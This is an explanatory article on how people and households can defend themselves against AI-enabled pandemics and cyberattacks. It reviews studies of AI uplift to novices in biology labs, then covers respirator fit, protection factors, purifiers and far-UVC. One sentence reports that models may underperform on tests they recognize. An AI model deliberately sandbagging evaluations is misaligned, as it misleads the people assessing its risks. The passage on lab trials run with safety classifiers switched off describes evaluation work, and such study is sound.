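# Individual-level defenses against AI-enabled biological and cyber threats

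## What are the threats, and what counts as defending oneself?

Individual-level defenses, such as masks, air filters and software updates, are things that people, households and small groups can buy, build or do to protect themselves from an attack. Interest in them has grown because artificial intelligence (AI) may make it easier to cause an engineered pandemic or carry out a cyberattack. An engineered pandemic begins with a pathogen that someone deliberately made or modified. In a cyberattack, someone breaks into computers to steal, spy, extort or disrupt.

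The idea of civilians defending themselves predates AI-enabled threats. Two years after the anthrax letters of 2001, the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published *Individual Preparedness and Response to Chemical, Radiological, Nuclear, and Biological Terrorist Attacks* (Davis, LaTourrette and colleagues, 2003), which gives the public simple rules for responding to attacks with unconventional weapons. The rules are meant to apply whatever the scale of the attack or the government's alert level. When RAND researchers returned to biological defense in 2025, they wrote mainly for policymakers and philanthropists and proposed stockpiles and national monitoring. How much a person can still do alone is an open question, and the answer varies a lot by device.

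### How much does AI help an attacker?

Making a dangerous pathogen takes information, materials and skill. Much of the information has been public for years. The need for skill has reassured biosecurity specialists, because reading about laboratory work does not teach anyone to do it. The skill depends on what they call tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in the laboratory and rarely write down.

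AI could lower this barrier in several ways. A chatbot can gather scattered literature, explain it to a beginner, help with a plan and suggest why an experiment failed. It can also help trained scientists work across disciplines, as the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, though specialists in the relevant field mostly gain speed and breadth. Models trained on genetic data can propose new sequences. In September 2025 scientists used one to design viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs outperformed their natural relatives. The podcast host Robert Wiblin recounts this in an interview with Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. These tools don't provide a laboratory, equipment or materials.

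AI models already beat specialists on written tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, participants identify the cause of a failed experiment from a description or picture. Virologists answering only questions in their declared areas of expertise scored 22%, and teams of them about 40%, Moulange told Wiblin. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45% in early 2025, ahead of 94% of the individual experts, according to the AI evaluation organization METR (2026). Models also help beginners, at least with computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as those with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts.

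Results from a real laboratory look quite different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped lab in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The tasks together modeled the production of a virus, and participants were given no protocols or training in techniques. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

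With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a serious hindrance to a more than twofold benefit. Partial progress is somewhat more informative. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, though its interval also includes no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

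Either poor manual skill or bad advice from the chatbots could explain this result, and newer models would make much more difference if the problem was bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found a good deal of bad advice. At one stage, about half of the AI users who got as far as requesting materials never had a workable plan, so their manual skill hardly mattered. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This makes the trial much less reassuring about current models, though only a new trial could show how many people would finish with their help.

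Some specialists think the skill barrier was always lower than people assumed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, and that treating the two as one barrier makes it look higher than it is. The trial's results are slightly at odds with this, since 94% of participants did not succeed despite having eight weeks in a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts. A determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, but would also need to find a laboratory.

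People with some expertise may be a greater concern than novices. Moulange and colleagues compared five types of attacker, from lone beginners to highly capable groups, and expect AI to help those in the middle most, because beginners fail even with coaching and the most capable groups hardly need it. Someone with doctoral training in one field and gaps in others stands to gain the most. The evidence here comes largely from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a trial that Anthropic reported in April 2026, participants drew up virology protocols on paper. Those with the company's newest model made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.5 for those with its predecessor and 11.6 for those with only the internet. A plan with four critical errors would still fail, but newer models are clearly reducing the number of errors.

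By September, Anthropic had judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It reached the same view of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. These are a developer's judgments of its own products, and the company held the first "with some uncertainty". Most users also can't get all the help the model is capable of giving, because the public versions have safeguards against such requests, including the latest version, presented in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Actual misuse seems to fit Moulange's picture. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) describes five cases of risky biological research that the company found among its users, all involving scientists.

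*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls the evidence on biological assistance "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", which seems fair. It also notes that models may underperform on tests they recognize, which is a reason to distrust low scores. Current evidence suggests that AI helps a great deal with written tasks, gives beginners at most modest help in the laboratory, and probably helps people with some training more than it helps beginners. People with some training are the most worrying group, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with them.

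The evidence is clearer for cyberattacks. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) summarizes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which advanced models scouted simulated corporate networks, exploited flaws in them and then took extensive control.

### Three pandemics that defeat different defenses

Defenses against disease fall into two broad groups, detection and countermeasures. Detection means noticing that a pathogen is spreading and assessing how bad it is. Countermeasures limit the harm, either with drugs and vaccines or by keeping the pathogen out of people's bodies. Even an excellent defense can be useless against some outbreaks, so planners need to know which outbreaks each defense doesn't work against.

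*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a pandemic could bring down a society. "Wildfire" is a visibly lethal disease that spreads fast enough to stop essential services, and "Stealth" is a mild-looking infection that does its damage years later. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, RAND researchers Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) use three categories, which they name fast, silent and saturating. They credit the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, for such categories.

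| Scenario | What spreads | What it defeats | RAND's proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | A lethal airborne pathogen that passes quickly between people | Countermeasures, which arrive too late or in too small a quantity | Reusable respirators and cleaner air for critical workers |
| Silent | An airborne pathogen that infects much of the population before symptoms show | Detection | Routine genetic sequencing of wastewater and nasal swabs |
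| Saturating | An airborne pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment | Countermeasures, especially keeping away from other people | Filtered shelters and fully enclosed suits |

In the fast scenario, the disease would spread too quickly for vaccines to arrive in time. Patel and colleagues count about 16 million critical workers in the United States, meaning people who must leave home to keep water, power, food, health care and similar services running. They consider an outbreak that starts with one case and doubles every 3.43 days, the estimated pace in the Chinese province of Hubei after its first strict lockdowns in 2020. Infecting half of these workers, or eight million people, would take about 23 doublings, or 79 days (log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 22.9, and 22.9 × 3.43 ≈ 79). The US government aims to have a vaccine for everyone 130 days after detection. If an attacker infected a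 hundred people at the outset, the same formula gives about 56 days instead of 79. The model is crude because it ignores how spread slows as fewer uninfected people remain, but the gap between 79 and 130 days is large. There is also a similar precedent in the Omicron variant of the Covid virus, which infected about a quarter of North Americans within 100 days of its first sequencing, according to Gopal and colleagues.

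In the silent scenario, every countermeasure may be stockpiled but go unused, because an ordinary doctor would see nothing unusual. RAND proposes metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Detection may not be enough, though. Gopal and colleagues ask whether governments would take costly steps while hospitals are empty, no one has died and only scientists are alarmed.

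In the saturating scenario, unlike the other two, staying home is not safe. If the pathogen grows in soil or water or lingers in dust, people can be exposed even if they avoid each other. The usual example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

These scenarios are stress tests rather than forecasts. Patel and colleagues assume that every infected person dies, though they are "not confident" that pathogens with such properties are biologically plausible. Engineers do something similar when they design a bridge for more than its expected load. The paper also assumes that governments act at once, the public complies fully, and no critical worker stays home out of fear. Assuming total lethality makes its equipment requirements stricter than most outbreaks would demand, but assuming near-perfect conduct could make them too lenient. The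 assumption about conduct matters more for judging what ordinary people would manage in practice.

### Who buys a defense, and who keeps it working?

A defense needs someone to pay for it and someone to run it, often not the same party. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

- A person or household buys a mask, keeps a supply of food or installs an update.
- A group or building, such as an employer, a school or a landlord, runs the ventilation, checks that masks fit and manages shared computers.
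- A supplier or industry makes the filters and the software, and decides how long to go on supporting them.
- A state certifies products, keeps stockpiles, watches for outbreaks and pursues attackers.

A person can own a first-level defense and still depend on the other levels. Anyone can own a respirator, a mask that seals to the face and filters the air its wearer breathes in. Its protection factor is the particle concentration outside divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 means that 1% of the particles get in. But leakage around the edge usually matters more than what gets through the filter, so most wearers need a fit test, which employers commonly arrange. The wearer also needs the manufacturer to keep making filters that fit the mask. Buyers can hardly judge a filter by eye, so somebody has to test and certify it, which a government institute does in the United States.

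A phone needs more continuous help from others than a respirator does. Phone software contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. An exploit is the method or code that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is the update that removes the vulnerability. The owner can install a patch within minutes, but usually only the supplier can write it, after someone has found and reported the flaw. On a work phone, the employer may decide when to install it. Government agencies warn about flaws that attackers are using and prosecute some of the attackers. Without this outside help, a stored respirator would still work, but the phone would become less safe each month as attackers found flaws that nobody was fixing.

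Some defenses clean the air in a room and so protect everyone in it, including people who paid nothing for them. Engineers measure this protection in equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the number of room volumes of clean air per hour that would remove pathogens as fast as the room's ventilation, filters and germicidal light remove or inactivate them. In a well-mixed room with no new source, n eACH removes a share of 1 − e⁻ⁿ of the airborne pathogens in an hour, or about 63% for one eACH, 86% for two and 95% for three. One eACH removes less than 100% because the clean air mixes with the dirty air, so some of the air that leaves is already clean.

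Economists call this sort of spillover an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of someone's choice that falls on other people. A person who filters what they breathe out spares others some exposure, and a person who leaves a home router unpatched may give attackers a machine to use against strangers. A public good, such as a national warning system for new diseases, is something that people cannot be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. People who weigh only their own costs and benefits will tend to spend too little on public goods and on defenses that also protect others, which is the usual argument for organizing a defense at the level of a building, an industry or a state.

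### Protecting oneself, slowing the spread, keeping society running

People who disagree about whether a defense "works" often have different aims in mind. One aim is to protect oneself by lowering one's own chance of infection or loss. Another is to slow an epidemic by lowering the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects (called R0 at the start of an outbreak). The epidemic shrinks only when R is below 1.

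A measure can protect its users well and still leave an epidemic growing. Gopal and colleagues cite an R0 of about 2.79 for the original Covid virus. If everyone adopted a measure that prevented half of all transmission, R would fall to about 1.4. The epidemic would still grow, though far more slowly, and the tenth round of infections from a single case would number about 28 instead of about 28,600. To make it shrink, people would have to prevent more than 1 − 1/2.79, or about 64%, of transmission. Many respirators also fully protect an infected wearer but do very little for others in the room, because a valve lets breath out unfiltered.

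Keeping society running is measured differently, by whether enough critical workers can and will do their jobs. Patel and colleagues set the threshold at half of them, which they call arbitrary. Their assumptions leave out willingness, which Gopal and colleagues treat as a central concern. If workers believe the danger to their families is too great, they will stay home even while case numbers fall, and households that run short of food or water will then have to go out and mix with other people. Good masks and stored food therefore protect a family only while the food lasts and the water supply works.

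The aims sometimes compete. A household that buys respirators in the first week of an outbreak may be taking them from a nurse or a power-plant operator. Buying them years earlier avoids this problem and may help keep a respirator factory in business.

Digital defenses follow much the same pattern. A backup of family photographs protects their owner from extortion but does not slow an attack that is spreading between machines. Installing security updates promptly does both if enough people do it. Neither measure keeps a hospital open when attackers have shut down its computers.

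## How much protection does a respirator give one person?

A respirator can protect its wearer from any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified, because it removes particles whatever they carry. The filter rarely limits how much it protects, which usually depends more on the seal against the face, how consistently the person wears it and whether the people nearby are wearing one too.

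### Filters and gaps

The filter is a mat of fine plastic fibers, and most of the spaces between them are much wider than the particles the filter catches. Air bends around each fiber. Large particles have too much momentum to follow it, so they hit the fiber and stick. Air molecules knock very small particles around until they touch a fiber. In most modern masks, the fibers also carry a lasting electric charge that attracts particles. Medium-sized particles are the hardest to stop because they are light enough to follow the air but too heavy for air molecules to knock around much.

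Particles of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 micrometers are the hardest to filter, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Principles of Physiology and Respirator Performance* (2003), and American certification tests use particles of about 0.3 micrometers. The tests also neutralize the particles' charge and draw air through the filter at 85 liters a minute, several times the rate of quiet breathing. An N95 filter must stop at least 95% of particles in these tests, and a P100 filter at least 99.97%. Both usually do better in normal use because the conditions are less demanding.

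Air that leaks in around the edge of a respirator bypasses the filter. If 2% of each breath comes through gaps, even a perfect filter gives a protection factor of only 50. A denser filter can increase the leakage because it is harder to breathe through, so more of the air comes in around the edge (Persson, *Side-leakage of face mask*, 2021).

Bagheri, Thiede and colleagues (2021), in *An upper bound on one-to-one exposure to infectious human respiratory particles*, measured how many particles got past an FFP2 mask, roughly the European equivalent of an N95, on seven volunteers. The mask's filter let through less than 0.02% of particles above 0.3 micrometers. But when the volunteers put the mask on without shaping the nosepiece, a median of 53% of the smallest particles measured got in. Pressing the nosepiece to the nose reduced this to 12.5%, and sticking it down with double-sided tape reduced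 it to 2.3%. These leaks correspond to protection factors of about 2, 8 and 43. A surgical mask let in 76%, although its fabric stopped about 95% of such particles. Larger particles leaked much less, and most other studies have found less leakage from adjusted masks than this one.

Buyers can't tell from the packaging how well a mask will protect them. *The critical importance of mask seals on respirator performance* points out that the standard tests of mask classes don't account for gaps between the mask and the face, which grow with reuse, careless wearing and movement. In *The protective performance of reusable cloth face masks, disposable procedure masks*, for example, the material of KN95 masks, which are made to a Chinese standard, filtered about as well as that of N95s, but the masks protected trained wearers substantially less.

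### Choosing a type

The National Academies' *Reusable elastomeric respirators in health care* (2019) describes the three main kinds of respirator that hospitals use. A disposable N95 is made of filter material. An elastomeric respirator has a rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters, and the wearer can clean and reuse it for months. A powered respirator has a battery-driven blower that pushes filtered air into a hood or facepiece, so a loose-fitting one needs no fit test. Surgical masks aren't respirators because they don't seal to the face.

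The factors for respirators in the table come from Patel and colleagues. Prices are approximate.

| Type | Official US factor | Average in simulated work | Price | Reuse | Filters exhaled breath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | None | Usually below 10 | $0.05–0.10 | Disposable | Partly; air escapes at the sides |
| Disposable N95 | 10 | 100–1,000 | $0.50–1 | Designed for one use | Yes, without a valve |
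| Elastomeric half-mask | 10 | 100–1,000 | $20–80 | Months, with cleaning | Only some models |
| Powered respirator | 25, or 1,000 if the maker demonstrates it | 100–1,000 with a loose facepiece; 10,000–100,000 with a hood or helmet | $600–2,500 | Years, with charging and new filters | Rarely |

For a household, the elastomeric half-mask looks like the best value. After a few weeks of daily use, it costs less than N95s, and it doesn't need electricity. Filters keep for about two to five years in storage and facepieces for five to ten. The drawbacks mostly involve comfort. The National Academies list heat, skin irritation, the effort of breathing, carbon dioxide buildup and difficulty communicating. A powered respirator makes breathing easier, but the wearer has to carry a blower and keep its battery charged.

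Many elastomeric masks also have an exhalation valve. Kang, Park and Park (2021), in *Particle leakage through the exhalation valve on a face mask*, simulated breathing through valved masks and found that they protected the wearer reasonably well during inhalation, but that a fast jet carried particles out through the valve during exhalation. To protect others from an infected wearer (source control), a mask needs a filter over the valve or no valve. Patel and colleagues know of no major valveless elastomeric model from before 2020, but several are now on sale.

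### Why the official factor is 10

American regulators assign half-masks a protection factor of 10, while Patel and colleagues base their plans on a factor of 200 for elastomeric half-masks. Both figures are defensible because they measure different things.

The figure of 200 comes from *Comparison of Simulated Workplace Protection Factors Offered by N95 and P100* (He, Vo and colleagues, 2015). Twenty-five volunteers breathed deeply, turned their heads, bent over and made scooping motions in a chamber full of fine salt particles while instruments counted particles inside and outside the mask. The two elastomeric models with N95 filters had average protection factors between 108 and 358, depending on the model and particle size. The official factor instead approximates the protection that the worst-protected 5% of wearers get at work, so that an employer can rely on it for almost everybody.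 In the chamber, with the smallest particles, the 5th percentile was 41 for one model and 111 for the other.

That still leaves a gap between 41 and 10. All the volunteers had recently passed a fit test, and He and colleagues expect lower protection during harder physical work. Without fit testing, the worst-fitting respirators protect much less. In one earlier study they cite, the 5% of N95 wearers with the leakiest fit had at least 33% of particles leak in, a protection factor of 3 or less. Among wearers who had passed a fit test, the leakiest 5% had at least 4% leak in, a factor of 25 or less. In another study, 29% of all wearers had a factor below 10, compared with 9% of those who had passed a fit test.

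A fit test can use a particle counter or the wearer's sense of taste. In the taste version, a helper sprays a sweet or bitter mist around the wearer's head, and if the wearer tastes it, the mask leaks. Someone who buys a respirator without testing its fit has little reason to assume more than tenfold protection, and may get less.

The filter matters more when the mask seals well. When the same volunteers wore elastomeric masks with P100 filters, the averages rose to between about 6,000 and 12,600. Less than 0.02% of particles were getting in through the filter or around the seal, so the N95 filters must have been the main limit before. P100 filters would make little difference to a leaky mask, but they are probably worth having for anyone whose mask fits well, and the figure of 200 may then be too low.

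An average protection factor can also overstate how well a group is protected. If one worker has a factor of 400 and another a factor of 100, the geometric mean, the kind of average used in these tests, is 200. But their respirators let in 0.25% and 1% of particles, or 0.625% on average, which corresponds to a factor of 160.

### One mask or two

The protection factor someone needs depends on how contaminated the air is, which depends partly on what other people are wearing. Patel and colleagues derive the required factor in five steps, using a version of the Wells-Riley model, a standard way to estimate airborne infection indoors.

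1. A room of volume v contains k infectious people, who each shed r pathogen particles an hour. If their masks have an outward protection factor Pₒ, they add kr/Pₒ particles to the air every hour.
2. Ventilation, filters and other processes remove particles at a rate λ, in room volumes per hour. With n particles in the air, λn disappear every hour.
3. The number in the air settles where the two rates are equal, so n = kr/(Pₒλ).
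4. Someone who breathes b cubic meters an hour for t hours, through a mask with an inward factor Pᵢ, inhales (n/v) × bt/Pᵢ particles, which equals krbt/(vPᵢPₒλ).
5. To keep this below the infectious dose x, the three protective terms must satisfy PᵢPₒλ ≥ (k/v) × btr/x.

For their severe case, Patel and colleagues assume that an emergency responder spends 100 hours of an outbreak in crowded spaces with one infectious person per 10 cubic meters, and breathes one cubic meter of air an hour. (k/v) × bt is then 10. They also assume that each infectious person sheds 10,000 particles an hour, somewhat more than they estimate for the most infectious 5% of measles patients, and that a single particle is enough to infect. The product of inward factor, outward factor and air cleaning rate must then reach 100,000 per hour.

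If everyone wears a respirator with a protection factor of 200 in both directions, the combined factor is 200 × 200 = 40,000, and the room needs only 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). If only one person wears one, the outward factor is 1 and the room needs 500 eACH, equivalent to replacing all the air every seven seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other masks and for a pathogen that people shed at a hundredth of the rate.

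| Who wears what | eACH needed, severe case | eACH needed, shedding 100 times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wears a mask | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone, factor 10 both ways | 1,000 | 10 |
| One person, factor 200 | 500 | 5 |
| One person, powered respirator with a factor of 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Everyone, factor 200 both ways | 2.5 | 0.025 |

A good half-mask can therefore adequately protect a person acting alone against the weaker pathogen, but the severe one would require a powered respirator and good air cleaning. Exposure time matters as much as equipment. For someone who spends only 10 hours of the outbreak in shops, with one infectious person per 1,000 cubic meters, the requirement for the severe pathogen falls from 100,000 to 100 per hour. A lone wearer of the 200-factor mask would then need 0.5 eACH. The highest requirements apply to people who have to keep working near the sick.

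The model is too strict for most diseases, partly because it treats a single particle as enough to infect, which is true of few pathogens, and because its pathogen never dies in the air. Other assumptions make it too lenient. For example, it spreads particles evenly through the room, but the air close to an infected person contains many more of them. Bagheri and colleagues calculated upper limits on the risk of catching the Covid virus at close range. A listener in a well-adjusted FFP2 mask, 1.5 meters from an infected person talking without one, had up to about a 10% risk in 20 minutes. When both wore one, the risk stayed below 1% for an hour, even with no distance between them to dilute the breath.

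The evidence for the advantage of two-way masking is weaker than the evidence for the inward factors. Patel and colleagues assume that a mask without a valve filters as well outward as inward. Bagheri and colleagues assume the same because they had no reliable way to measure outward leakage on people.

Even at the threshold, which limits the average dose to one particle, about 63% of people inhale at least one particle if particles arrive at random. That may be tolerable in a plan that aims to keep half the critical workers healthy, since most of them face less exposure than this. An individual who wanted to cut that risk to 10% in the same conditions would need about 9.5 times as much protection, which raises the requirement from 2.5 to about 24 eACH even when everyone wears a mask.

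### Taking the mask off

The model's most optimistic assumption is that nobody removes a mask indoors. If a person goes without a respirator for a share u of the exposure time and gets a protection factor of F while wearing it, the average share of particles that gets in is u + (1 − u)/F. The effective protection factor is 1 divided by that sum, so it cannot exceed 1/u, however good the respirator is.

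| Factor with the mask on | Off 1% of the time | Off 5% of the time | Off 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 67 | 18 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 10 |

Taking off a respirator with a protection factor of 10,000 for 1% of an eight-hour shift, or about five minutes, reduces its effective protection factor by 99%. If the half-mask is off for the same time, the expensive respirator protects only about 1.5 times as well. If both are off for 10% of the shift, they protect nearly equally. For a long day among infected people, a somewhat worse mask that the wearer can tolerate is likely to protect better than a better one they take off for every conversation.

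The timing of mask breaks also matters. If everyone has a 200-factor mask and takes it off 1% of the time, at unrelated moments, the severe case requires about 22 eACH instead of 2.5. If they all take their breaks together in the same room, it requires roughly 1,000 eACH. Eating outdoors or in shifts would avoid most of this increase. Patel and colleagues assume that workers eat, drink and sleep only outdoors or at home.

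### What the trials found

Researchers have argued for years about the randomized trials that test how much protection remains in ordinary use. The best-known summary is *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, a 2023 review by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. In six community trials with 13,919 people, those assigned to masks were 1.01 times as likely as the others to have laboratory-confirmed influenza or Covid (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.42). In five trials that compared N95-type respirators with surgical masks, the risk of confirmed influenza with respirators was 1.10 times the risk with surgical masks (0.90 to 1.34).

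The review called the effects uncertain, judged most trials to be at high or unclear risk of bias, and noted that many participants didn't follow the instructions. Its lead author, Tom Jefferson, was less cautious in public. "Makes no difference—none of it," he said of the different kinds of masks, as Scientific American reported.

Low adherence seriously weakens the skeptical reading. In *Facemask against viral respiratory infections among Hajj pilgrims*, 24.7% of pilgrims in tents that received masks wore them daily, compared with 14.3% in the other tents. That difference in use is too small to show much about whether masks work. Ratnayake (2026), in *Mechanisms Matter*, reviewed the five trials comparing respirators with surgical masks and found similar problems. In a trial of Sydney parents with a sick child, adherence had fallen to 31% for surgical masks and 25% for respirators by the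 fifth day, and some parents slept unmasked in the child's room. In two of the hospital trials, staff wore their masks only within one or two meters of a patient who seemed ill, or during risky procedures. They would have been unprotected during much of their exposure if the virus stays in the air or spreads from people without symptoms.

One trial tested this directly among 1,669 hospital workers in Beijing. Respiratory illness affected 17.1% of those who wore surgical masks throughout their shifts, 11.8% of those who wore N95s only for high-risk procedures and 7.2% of those who wore N95s all the time. The rates of confirmed viral infection were 3.3%, 3.3% and 2.2%, and the differences were not statistically significant. *The efficacy of medical masks and respirators against respiratory infection* (MacIntyre, Chughtai and colleagues, 2017) pooled this trial with an earlier one in the same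 city and found the lowest rates of every outcome with continuous N95 use. The case for continuous wearing is plausible and fits the arithmetic above, but it depends mostly on two trials by one research group. The earlier trial is also hard to reconcile with the laboratory work on fit, since workers who had no fit test caught slightly fewer infections than those who had one.

Critics also object that the trials mostly measured protection of the wearer and left out source control, as The Conversation's *Yes, masks reduce the risk of spreading COVID* argues. If two-way masking is as powerful as the room model implies, a trial in which only some people in each room wear masks will miss most of the benefit. That is a good reason not to use the Cochrane figures to predict the effect of universal masking. It doesn't make them less relevant to someone who wears a respirator alone, because the trials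 tried to measure that situation.

A Norwegian trial comes closest to measuring how much a mask protects a lone wearer. Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues (2024), in *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces*, asked some adults to wear a surgical mask in public for 14 days and others to go without. About 9% of the mask group reported respiratory infection symptoms, compared with 12% of the control group, a difference of 3.2 percentage points (confidence interval 1.3 to 5.2). The trial found no significant effect on reported Covid, though the interval was wide. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. According to Science Norway's *New study*, 20.7% of the control group dropped out, compared with 13.7% of the mask group. Despite these limitations, a reduction of about a quarter is believable for a leaky mask worn for part of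 the day.

Non-randomized studies are far more favorable. *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2* reports that 31 of 34 community studies found a benefit, but people who choose to wear masks may also avoid crowds. Much of the disagreement comes from which studies reviewers choose to include. Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence*, found about 300 studies of masks, only 26 of them randomized, and 66 reviews that drew on different subsets and reached conflicting conclusions.

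None of these trials tested well-fitted elastomeric masks on people who believed that an infection would probably kill them. Fear might improve adherence a great deal, but hot masks would still be uncomfortable and people would have to remove them to eat. The debate over routine use continues. *WHO urged to make respirator masks the standard for workers* (Mahase, 2026) reports that in January 2026 about 50 experts asked the World Health Organization to recommend respirators for health workers "in every encounter in all healthcare settings". Their list of suitable devices included elastomeric masks, which the National Academies had found in regular use at only a few American health facilities.

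## How do air filters and far-UVC lamps clean a room?

Clean air protects people while they eat, sleep or talk with their masks off, and requires little of them beyond leaving a machine on. A filter removes particles from the air, while an ultraviolet lamp leaves them there but damages the microbes in them so they can no longer infect anyone. Both effects can be measured in equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). A typical insulated house gets about 0.5 air changes an hour through leaks, and an office ventilation system might supply 1.5, compared with 10 to 20 in hospitals and aircraft, according to *The economics of putting germicidal light in every room*, an episode of the Complex Systems podcast. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a target of 5.

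### Fans and filters

A portable purifier uses a fan to pull air through a filter. Its clean air delivery rate (CADR) is the airflow multiplied by the share of particles that the filter catches. Dividing the CADR by the volume of the room gives the equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). A room of 30 square meters with a 2.5-meter ceiling holds 75 cubic meters of air, so a purifier that delivers 300 cubic meters of clean air an hour provides 300/75 = 4 eACH. A homemade unit that delivers 1,200 provides 16.

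A home-made air purifier can deliver more clean air than a commercial one, even though its filter catches a smaller share of particles. Most commercial purifiers have a HEPA filter, which is about as efficient as a P100 respirator filter. Home-made units use MERV-13 filters, a grade meant for building ventilation. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) reports that these catch less than 75% of particles between 0.3 and 1 micrometer and over 90% of larger ones. But air passes through them more easily, so a cheap fan can move a lot of it, and the filter can catch on a later pass what it missed on the first. A filter that catches 60% of the particles in 2,000 cubic meters of air delivers as much clean air as a perfect filter that handles 1,200.

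The best-known home-made design is the Corsi-Rosenthal box, a box fan taped to four or five MERV-13 filters. In laboratory tests collected by Lerner and colleagues, its CADR was about 765 cubic meters an hour with four filters and between 1,020 and 1,440 with five. Across both versions, that is roughly 10 to 19 eACH in the example room. The box costs less than $100 to build. Running it 12 hours a day costs about $50 a year for electricity and $30 to $40 for new filters.

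The main drawback of both kinds is noise, which leads people to turn them down or off. Home-made units with computer fans are much quieter. Lerner and colleagues also recommend several small units instead of one large one, partly because a single unit can draw contaminated air past the people sitting next to it.

Owners of buildings with ducts can install better filters in them. CDC's *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024) recommends MERV-13 or better if the system can handle it. Many systems can't, because their blowers are too weak for a dense filter. Duct filters also can't clean air until it has crossed the room and reached a duct. Lerner and colleagues cite a simulated office where a filter finer than MERV-13 helped no more than 1.37 extra air changes an hour would have. They also warn buyers about ionizers, plasma devices and ozone generators, which nobody has shown to reduce infections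 in real buildings.

### What extra clean air does to a room

In the Wells-Riley model, doubling the removal rate halves the steady concentration of particles in a room. If ventilation supplies one air change an hour, adding a purifier that provides 4 equivalent air changes an hour (eACH) raises the total from 1 to 5 and cuts the steady concentration by 80%. The same purifier cuts the concentration by much less in a room that already has good ventilation.

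| Clean air added | Share remaining if ventilation supplies 1 | Share remaining if ventilation supplies 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 eACH | 20% | 60% |
| 16 eACH | 6% | 27% |
| 35 eACH | 3% | 15% |

The room also clears faster after the infected person leaves. Removing 95% of what they left behind takes about three hours at one air change an hour, but 36 minutes at five.

These figures apply to people who breathe the mixed air of the room. A purifier in the corner can't clean an infected person's breath before it reaches a listener sitting face to face with them. Suppose this listener gets nine-tenths of their exposure directly from the other person's breath and one-tenth from the room air. Adding 4 eACH removes 80% of the exposure from the room air, so total exposure falls by only 8%, far less than it would with a mask.

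### How far-UVC light damages microbes

Conventional germicidal lamps emit ultraviolet light at 254 nanometers, which DNA and RNA absorb strongly. *Ultraviolet Sensing-Guided Biomedical Systems* explains that the light fuses neighboring bases (the letters of the genetic code), so the microbe can no longer copy itself. The light damages human cells in the same way, so people must stay out of the beam.

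Far-UVC lamps usually contain krypton and chlorine and emit at 222 nanometers, where proteins absorb much more of the light. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that a virus's proteins absorb most of the energy and pass it to nearby genetic material, which then breaks or sticks to the protein. The details are still uncertain.

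Strong absorption by proteins also explains why far-UVC is safer for people. A virus or bacterium is so small that the light goes through it, but skin has an outer layer of dead, protein-filled cells that absorbs nearly all the light before it reaches living cells. The eye has no dead layer, but the light mostly stops in the tear film and the outermost cells of the cornea, which the body constantly replaces. But dirt can shield a microbe as well. *Evaluation of ultraviolet irradiation at 254 nm and 222 nm*, a 2026 study of norovirus on surfaces, found that roughness and organic matter interfered more with 222-nanometer light than with 254-nanometer light.

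### How bright a lamp may be

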